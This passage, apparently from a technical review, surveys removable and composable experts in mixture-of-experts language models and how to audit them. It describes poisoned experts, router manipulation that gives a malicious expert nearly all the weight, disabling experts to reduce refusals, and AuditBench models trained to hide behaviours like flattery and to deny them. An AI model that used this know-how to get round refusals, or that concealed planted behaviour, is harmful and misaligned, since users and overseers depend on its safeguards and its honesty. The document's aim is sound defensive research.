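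The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched filtering on both permitted and forbidden subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model. GRAM needed only one run, and its four modules can be combined in 16 ways.

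GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of MaxEnt, an unlearning method. This was a mild test, because the attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect that more tokens would restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models.

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when the researchers hid the labels of half the training data. Its compute ratio on forbidden subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering treats unlabelled virology as general text, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM runs unlabelled text through all its modules, and a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb most of the virology in that text. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly. If it's right, it matters in practice because nobody can label every dangerous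 document in a training set of trillions of tokens.

Ordinary low-rank adapters, added to a model trained only on general text, did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment, but worse when labels were missing and when several adapters were active at once.

In tests on seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the compute ratio on forbidden subjects fell as the models grew, for both GRAM and filtering. But Roland and colleagues note in their summary that the larger models were still better at the forbidden subjects in absolute terms, and had only fallen further behind ordinary models of the same size. The researchers also trained just one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

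The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. All the tests measured how well the models predict text, so they don't show whether someone could get useful help with a dangerous task. The researchers also gave the models no instruction or safety training, and such training could mix the separated knowledge back together.

### FlexOlmo and the withdrawal of data

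The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) designed removable experts for a different purpose, to let organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a public dense model of seven billion parameters. Each data owner builds a small MoE model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward blocks. The owner trains one expert on its private data and keeps the other expert and the attention layers frozen. Because every private expert learns to work alongside the same public one, the private experts are also compatible with each other.

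The router needs no joint training either. Each expert i has its own row of numbers, rᵢ, and its score for a token vector x is rᵢ·x + bᵢ. The owner sets rᵢ to the average embedding of some private documents, then adjusts it while training the expert. The builder of the shared model stacks all the owners' rows into one router. The bias bᵢ is negative for private experts to compensate for each having been trained against only the public expert, not the other private ones.

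The largest version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, and uses four experts per token. It scored 52.4 on average over 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. To withdraw an owner's data, the builder deletes that owner's expert and router row. Because the private data never changed any other parameter, nothing learned from it remains. REX can't promise this, since it starts with a model that has already learned from the hazardous text. (An optional step weakens FlexOlmo's guarantee a little. It tunes the whole router on public documents that the owners chose for their resemblance to the private data.)

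Removing an expert guarantees that the data used to train it no longer influences the model, but the model may keep some of the same abilities. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. But the public model scored 76.0 for news writing without any dedicated news data, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Deleting a chemistry expert would likewise leave whatever chemistry the public model had learned.

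### Opt-out as a response to a harmful expert

Shi and colleagues briefly mention that their design could let researchers use an expert trained on toxic text to detect toxicity, while a product for the general public leaves it out. They don't test such an expert, or any other harmful one. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), an account of later work on FlexOlmo, discusses private data, smaller experts and new training methods, but not the removal of a malicious expert. No one appears to have published a test of this.

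Removal hardly needs testing if the builder skips the optional router tuning, because deleting a malicious expert then leaves exactly the same parameters as if the builder had never included it. This would no longer be true if the builder had trained the combined model further, because the other parts could have adapted to the malicious expert. Removal would also leave behind any changes by the attacker that had been merged into the attention parameters.

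The bigger difficulty is knowing which expert to remove. An organisation that withdraws its data says which expert is its own, but an attacker wouldn't. FlexOlmo also gives an attacker control over part of the router, which Kim and colleagues' attacker didn't have. Suppose the public expert scores 2.0 for a token and an honest contributor's private expert scores 1.5. If only those two are active, the private expert gets 38 per cent of the weight. An attacker who multiplied their row of the router by ten could raise the private expert's score to about 15 and its weight to more than 99.99 per cent. A builder could guard against this by limiting the length of each row, but a row that points towards harmful requests would be harder to spot.

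Removing the wrong expert can also make a model less safe. One of Kim and colleagues' poisoned models became far more harmful without its safe code expert. The risk could grow as developers make safety behaviour modular too. Ai2 describes BAR, a project that trains new capabilities in separate runs on a shared base, and lists refusing unsafe requests among the behaviours this stage of training shapes. A Danish project based on FlexOlmo aims to have users download only the experts they need. If a model's refusals depended on one expert, some users would leave it out.

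### Keeping unsafe experts and routing around them

Hashemzadeh and colleagues keep the dangerous knowledge in their adapters and rely on the routers to produce safe answers. In effect, they adopt the alignment shortcut on purpose. They wanted to replace flat refusals with answers that explain the risks and offer alternatives. Such answers are hard to collect. GPT-4 flatly refused about 75 per cent of their requests for them, so they had to keep asking.

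To test whether the harmful training mattered, they trained the routers on the same 800 safe answers each time and varied what the experts had learned. The table covers four categories of harmful request. GPT-4o scored how informative safe answers were on a scale from 1 to 10.

| What the experts learned from | Safe answers, range over categories | Average informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 74–94% | 7.5 |
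| A fixed refusal message | 98–100% | 5.2 |
| 8,000 safe, informative answers | 84–94% | 8.2 |
| Medicine, finance and similar subjects | 9–24% | 2.0 |

Experts trained on plenty of safe answers did best overall, but those trained on only 800 answered safely 73 per cent of the time, less often than the experts trained on harmful text. The case for using harmful data is therefore that it's cheap and plentiful. Hashemzadeh and colleagues accept that harmless data on closely matching topics might work just as well, since their medical and financial material didn't match the harm categories.

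They call the system robust against users who can reach it only through an interface, citing a 1 per cent success rate on HarmBench requests for PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. But on a sample from the collection that also supplied their harmful training data, PAIR succeeded 25 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent against another fine-tuned Mistral model. With the routers, the model also lost some ability on MMLU and in school mathematics.

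### If the router fails or the weights become public

| Design | If routing or switching fails | If the weights become public |
|---|---|---|
| REX, public version | The missing experts can't run | Fine-tuning can bring back what the other parameters hold |
| REX, full version | Users can still get hazardous answers | Everyone has the hazardous knowledge |
| GRAM, modules switched off | The wrong user may get a restricted module | Anyone can switch the modules on |
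| GRAM, modules deleted | The missing modules can't run | An attacker has to reteach the subject |
| FlexOlmo, expert deleted | The missing expert can't run | The public model's own knowledge remains |
| Unsafe adapters behind a safe router | Harmful answers are likely | Anyone can bypass the router |

The unsafe adapters depend most on their router. The model became unsafe without token-by-token routing, and switching off all the adapters would leave the unsafe base model. Hashemzadeh and colleagues treat restricting the release of the weights as their main safeguard.

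With GRAM, a user can't switch on a module by rewording a request, because the setting isn't part of the conversation, but a mistake in the company's access system could still switch one on. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's strength from zero to one restored the model's ability in that subject to the level of an ordinary model, so anyone who stole the complete weights could do the same without retraining.

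A developer who uses REX to delete experts from the public model but serves the complete model to vetted laboratories still has to protect the complete model from theft. REX's full Qwen model scored 81.7 on WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning, almost as high as the original.

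## Auditing one expert inside a composed model

A developer who can delete an expert still has to know which one to delete. The builder of a composed model can test each source model before extracting its blocks, because each source model can take a request and produce an answer by itself. An expert in a jointly trained model was never part of a separate model. It has no embeddings, attention or output layer of its own and only turns one vector of a few thousand numbers into another, so a developer cannot send it a harmful request and read the reply.

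Even a source model's test result only loosely predicts how its expert will behave after extraction. For example, the two poisoned mathematics experts were almost equally harmful alone but had very different effects in the composed model.

### The number of combinations

With four experts and top-2 routing, each layer has six possible pairs. A token passing through 28 layers could take any of 6²⁸ routes, or about 6 × 10²¹. Testing them all at a million routes per second would take nearly 200 million years. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses eight of 128 experts in each layer, which allows about 1.4 × 10¹² sets per layer. Each expert belongs to one sixteenth of those sets, or about 89 billion.

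A model in normal use probably takes only a small fraction of these routes. *BuddyMoE* (2025), a study of running MoE models with limited memory, found that some pairs of experts in a layer were used together far more often than others. This helps someone testing ordinary reliability, but an attacker can look for prompts that lead to rare combinations. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) reported "unsafe routes", routing configurations that turn safe answers into harmful ones.

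An expert's apparent value also changes with the experts beside it. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, scored each expert by how much it explains of the part of a token's vector that higher-ranked experts leave unexplained. If those experts leave 50 per cent of the vector unexplained and the next expert reduces this to 40 per cent, its score is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

In 39 comparisons for lower-ranked experts in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, the chosen expert always scored worse than its replacement when the experts ranked above it were also replaced. It always scored better when those higher-ranked experts were kept. An auditor can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same expert, depending on whether the higher-ranked experts are kept. The scores measure geometric fit, though, so they are weak evidence about harm. Even experts that added little by this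 measure often improved the model's next-word predictions.

### Four tests on a four-expert model

An auditor has four main ways to test an expert:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Send harmful requests to the source model | Whether the complete source model is harmful | How its blocks behave with other attention layers and experts |
| Record routing in the composed model | Which experts are active during harmful answers | Which active expert caused the harm, and what idle ones would do |
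| Remove the expert | Whether the answers depend on it | Harm on other prompts, and experts that can replace each other |
| Force the expert to be active | Harm that normal routing hides | Whether the forced combination ever occurs in use |

Suppose a model has a single MoE layer with experts for writing, code, biology and mathematics, and the mathematics expert is unsafe. Let d again be the model's score for starting its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" minus its score for "Sorry". Alone, the writing expert would give d = −6, the code expert −8, the biology expert −2 and the mathematics expert +5. If two experts are active with equal weight, d is the average of their values.

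| Active pair | d | More likely first word |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, code | −7 | Sorry |
| Code, biology | −5 | Sorry |
| Writing, biology | −4 | Sorry |
| Code, mathematics | −1.5 | Sorry |
| Writing, mathematics | −0.5 | Sorry |
| Biology, mathematics | +1.5 | Sure |

Suppose also that the router sends plain harmful requests to writing and code, and harmful requests disguised as biology calculations to biology and mathematics.

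Testing the source models immediately exposes the mathematics expert, because its source model would begin 99 per cent of its responses with "Sure". But the test doesn't reveal that the composed model complies only when biology is the other active expert.

Routing records are less helpful. The mathematics expert is never active on plain harmful requests, so it seems irrelevant. On the disguised requests, the biology and mathematics experts are both active in every harmful answer, so the records can't show which one caused the harm. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) describes a related limit in a simplified statistical model. If only one expert processes each input, the whole model's accuracy shows that each expert is accurate on the inputs it receives, but not that it would be accurate on others.

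(Routing records can also serve a different purpose. *RouteScan* (2026) uses traces of expert activity on the graphics processor to flag harmful requests without reading the text. This judges the request, not the expert.)

Removing an expert is more informative but can mislead. Suppose the router's third choice on the disguised requests is writing. Removing mathematics leaves biology and writing, and d falls from +1.5 to −4. Removing biology leaves mathematics and writing, and d falls from +1.5 to −0.5. The model refuses in both cases, so an auditor who counted only refusals would hold both experts equally responsible. The larger fall in d suggests that mathematics is more responsible. On plain requests, removing mathematics changes nothing.

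Forcing the mathematics expert to be active on plain requests can also falsely reassure an auditor who tries only one partner, because the model still refuses when the partner is writing or code. The values of d are again more useful than the answers. The average d over an expert's three possible partners is −0.2 for mathematics, −2.5 for biology, −3.8 for writing and −4.5 for code, which ranks the experts correctly. In a 28-layer model, an auditor who forced one expert to be active in every layer would still have 3²⁸ combinations of partners, about 2 × 10¹³, and could test only a sample of them.

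For a composed model, testing the sources is the obvious first step because it takes few resources and doesn't depend on routing. Removal and forcing can then show whether a suspect source matters in the mixture. All four tests could still miss a fault that is only in the routers.

### Do routing statistics predict the effect of removal?

Removing experts one by one takes a long time in a model with thousands of them. Developers who shrink MoE models often use routing statistics instead to choose which experts seem least important and can be deleted. An auditor could use the same statistics to decide which experts to examine. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether such statistics identify important experts in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

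Researchers tested four statistics for ranking experts: how often the router selects an expert, the size of its activations, how much those activations vary, and its average routing weight when active. In five layers of each model, they sampled 200 positions in Wikipedia text. At each position they set the output of the highest-ranked active expert to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token, then did the same for the lowest-ranked active expert. If a statistic is useful, zeroing the highest-ranked expert should reliably harm prediction more than zeroing the lowest-ranked one.

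Engmann and colleagues conclude that none of the four statistics predicts an expert's causal importance for individual tokens. None of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer met their standard for significance, and the effect size (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) was always below 0.23.

To show that the experiment could detect a real effect, the researchers ranked the active experts by their routing weight on the token itself. This ranking predicted the damage in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect size of 0.231. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the result passed only one of the two statistical tests they required at the corrected threshold. They had rejected the variation of activations in Qwen's last layer for the same reason, with an almost identical effect size of 0.222. With 200 positions and their strict threshold, the main test would detect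 a true effect of 0.2 only about 40 per cent of the time. The study is good evidence against a strong relationship, but a weak one could exist.

Another of their experiments, on OLMoE, helps explain why statistics predict so little. They removed up to seven of the eight active experts from one layer at a time. In the five early and middle layers they tested, this raised the average loss by at most 0.083, lowering the typical probability of the correct token by about 8 per cent. If almost any expert in a layer can be removed with little effect, no ranking of the experts will predict much.

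In the last layer, the average loss rose by 0.431, but the median increase was below 0.02. At the worst 5 per cent of positions, the loss rose by at least 2.6, enough to divide the correct token's probability by about 14. An auditor who looks only at averages could miss an expert that matters at a few positions, such as the first word of a refusal. Engmann and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, so their results can't show which experts support refusal.

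### Usage and influence on refusals

Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, asked a similar question about refusals in five MoE models. They ranked the experts in two ways, using 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. In the usage ranking, experts placed higher if the router selected them more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. In the sensitivity ranking, they placed higher if their router weights influenced the model's predictions more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The researchers then disabled sets of experts from each ranking and counted how many of 100 other harmful requests the models refused, labelling the answers by hand.

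Disabling experts chosen by the sensitivity ranking reduced refusals more than disabling the comparison set in 24 of 25 comparisons when the sets had equal numbers of experts, and in 24 of 25 when they handled roughly equal shares of the routing. It also reduced refusals more than the average of ten random sets in every comparison. The table gives the largest fall in refusals for each model when Siddiky and colleagues used the sensitivity ranking.

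| Model | Experts disabled | Routed experts in total | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 21 | 1,024 | 34 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 35 | 1,728 | 82 | 59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 | 6,144 | 94 | 74 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5 | 256 | 58 | 49 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 31 | 1,440 | 94 | 82 |

The answers remained coherent, so these models were actually complying with more requests. The sensitive experts tended to be in later layers, which might have explained their greater effect, so Siddiky and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same number of frequently used experts from each layer. The sensitivity ranking still did better in 23 cases and tied in two. In OLMoE, disabling the 21 frequently used experts raised refusals from 34 to 44.

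The 25 comparisons provide much weaker evidence than 25 independent ones would, because they come from five models, each tested with five overlapping sets of experts. The sensitivity score measures how well the model predicts the prompt, not whether it refuses, so it's unclear why the ranking works. The smallest set contained three experts, so the study can't identify any one expert as important. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

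The results for Mixtral show that the experts interact strongly. Disabling five experts reduced refusals from 58 to 49, but disabling six more raised them to 56. Nobody could have predicted this increase by adding up the effects of individual experts.

Usage may still be useful if the auditor measures it more carefully. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, disabling the 12 experts that SAFEx selected from repeated samples reduced refusals about as much as disabling the 57 that Siddiky and colleagues selected, though the two studies used different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable. Sensitivity does seem to be concentrated in fewer experts than usage is, at least in Mixtral. In Siddiky's earlier recordings of harmful prompts, 92 experts accounted for 80 per cent of the sensitivity, while 174 accounted for 80 per cent of the routing.

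An auditor also can't use a ranking by influence on refusal to determine whether an expert is harmful. The experts in the table supported refusals, so removing them made the models less safe. Repairing a suspect expert doesn't show that it was harmful either, because in the RASA study training randomly chosen experts also taught the models to refuse.

### Experts that are easier to interpret

An auditor could try to learn what an expert does by studying its neurons. This is difficult in dense models because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

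Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, measurements along the three directions give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that sets negative values to zero recovers the feature exactly. When the first two are present together, each measures only 0.5. This sharing, called superposition, therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. It makes auditing harder because a harmful feature may share its neurons with harmless ones.

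Sparse routing might reduce the need for this sharing, since each expert handles only some of the inputs. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained tiny networks to compress and reconstruct 100 artificial features, using 20 dimensions in total. Superposition fell as they divided those dimensions among more experts (4, 10 and then 20). But the dense network reconstructed the features more accurately, and Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large language models.

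Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts in grammar, LaTeX (a typesetting language), computer code and ordinary text, using between one and 64 neurons. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines missed and false detections and equals 1 for perfect detection. Classifiers scored higher on the MoE models than on the dense ones, especially when they could use only one neuron. Scores were higher on OLMoE than on a dense OLMo model with seven times as many active parameters. Mixtral, the least sparse of the MoE models, had a smaller advantage than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

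Some of the MoE advantage may come from how Herbst and colleagues made the comparison. They reported the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave OLMoE 1,024 chances and a dense model only one per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90 per cent of those tokens were examples of the concept, a classifier that always predicted the concept would have an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after routing, part of the neurons' apparent clarity could be due to the routing.

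They then tried to describe whole experts. For each one, they found the 20 passages in which it made its largest contributions and had Gemini 3 Flash write a one-sentence label. They measured a contribution as the size of the expert's output multiplied by its routing weight, because the router can select an expert that then adds almost nothing. Gemini then used the label to predict which of 20 other passages involved the expert. F1 was above 0.8 for most experts in the layers they studied.

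Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts mostly perform narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. A jointly trained model may therefore have no "chemistry expert" for an auditor to inspect.

To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences that should activate each of 30 OLMoE experts and calculated how much each expert contributed to the expected next word. In most cases, the target expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select it in 80 per cent of cases. They call this causal evidence, but they calculated each expert's contribution without removing the expert. An expert can contribute to a prediction that would hardly change without it, as happens in OLMoE's early layers.

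No one appears to have found a harmful expert by reading labels of this kind. None of the 58 concepts concerned harm, and the labels came from a general collection of text. In the four-expert example, the unsafe mathematics expert would probably make its largest contributions on worked calculations. Its label would be correct if it described only those calculations, but it would omit that the expert also helps with disguised harmful requests. Herbst and colleagues warn that a short label can hide such details and recommend checking labels by removing experts and trying unfamiliar inputs.

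Chaudhari and colleagues mention Monet, a design with a very large number of experts. Developers can edit a Monet model's capabilities by changing which experts are active. This is useful when they already know which capability to edit, but finding an unsafe expert that nobody suspects is harder.

### What whole-model audits achieve

An auditor can also look for hidden behaviour in the whole model without asking which expert produces it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for this purpose in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour.

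An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each test model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the test model to continue.

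Tools that read or changed the model's internal activations helped less. One model's hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation, in eight with a tool that lists the model's active features, and in 15 with the varied passages. The agent sometimes had accurate evidence from inside the models but still didn't guess the behaviour correctly.

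The success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training in concealment, and 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger concealment training. An audit in practice could be harder still, because the auditor may not know whether there is a planted behaviour to find, as the agent did in these tests.

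Some of the planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before testing its own auditing method. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all seven. The main AuditBench results come from a larger model, so the screening doesn't directly explain the agent's failures there.

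AuditBench can't show whether an auditor could find a harmful expert, because its test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B, which are both dense. An earlier test model from Anthropic, described in *Split Personality Training* (2026), is also based on Llama 3.3 70B. There appears to be no published benchmark in which auditors try to find a hidden behaviour planted in one expert.

The materials for such a benchmark already exist. Kim and colleagues poisoned single experts, and Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors that work through expert routing, though both studies tested attacks rather than audits. A benchmark could score auditors separately for describing the behaviour and for naming the expert. It would also need models with no harmful expert and models in which only the router causes the harm. Otherwise, auditors could score well by always naming the most active expert.

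### Testing again after a change

No study appears to have measured how much testing a composed model needs after an expert changes, but the way routing works gives some guidance.

Adding a fifth expert to a four-expert model with top-2 routing raises the number of possible expert pairs per layer from six to ten. Over 28 layers, fewer than one in a million of the new model's possible routes existed before. If the builder changes nothing else, the model's answer to a prompt stays the same unless some token selects the new expert. The builder could therefore rerun the old safety tests and re-examine only the answers that used the new expert, but this would save little work because, with even routing, nearly every answer would use it in some layer.

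The builder should also test the new expert's source model and force the composed model to use the new expert together with each old one. They should also repeat the tests of the old experts, because the new expert may displace one that used to produce refusals.

Removing an expert creates no new pairs, but it can make dangerous pairs more common. In the four-expert example, one of the six pairs complies with harmful requests. Deleting the harmless writing expert leaves three pairs, one of which still complies. A builder can delete a fourth expert without new tests only if they tested the three-expert model before adding it and have changed nothing else since.

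Updating an expert leaves the number of expert pairs unchanged, but half of them include the updated expert, so almost every token would pass through it in some layer. The update can also change routing in later layers. A small update to one expert therefore requires nearly as much testing of the whole system as adding a new expert.

Changes to the routers or the attention layers are easier to overlook because every expert's weights stay the same. These changes can alter which experts work together and the input each one receives, so earlier routing, removal and forcing results no longer apply. Only the tests of the source models remain valid. A builder who keeps safety records for each expert should also record the versions of the routers and attention layers in use.
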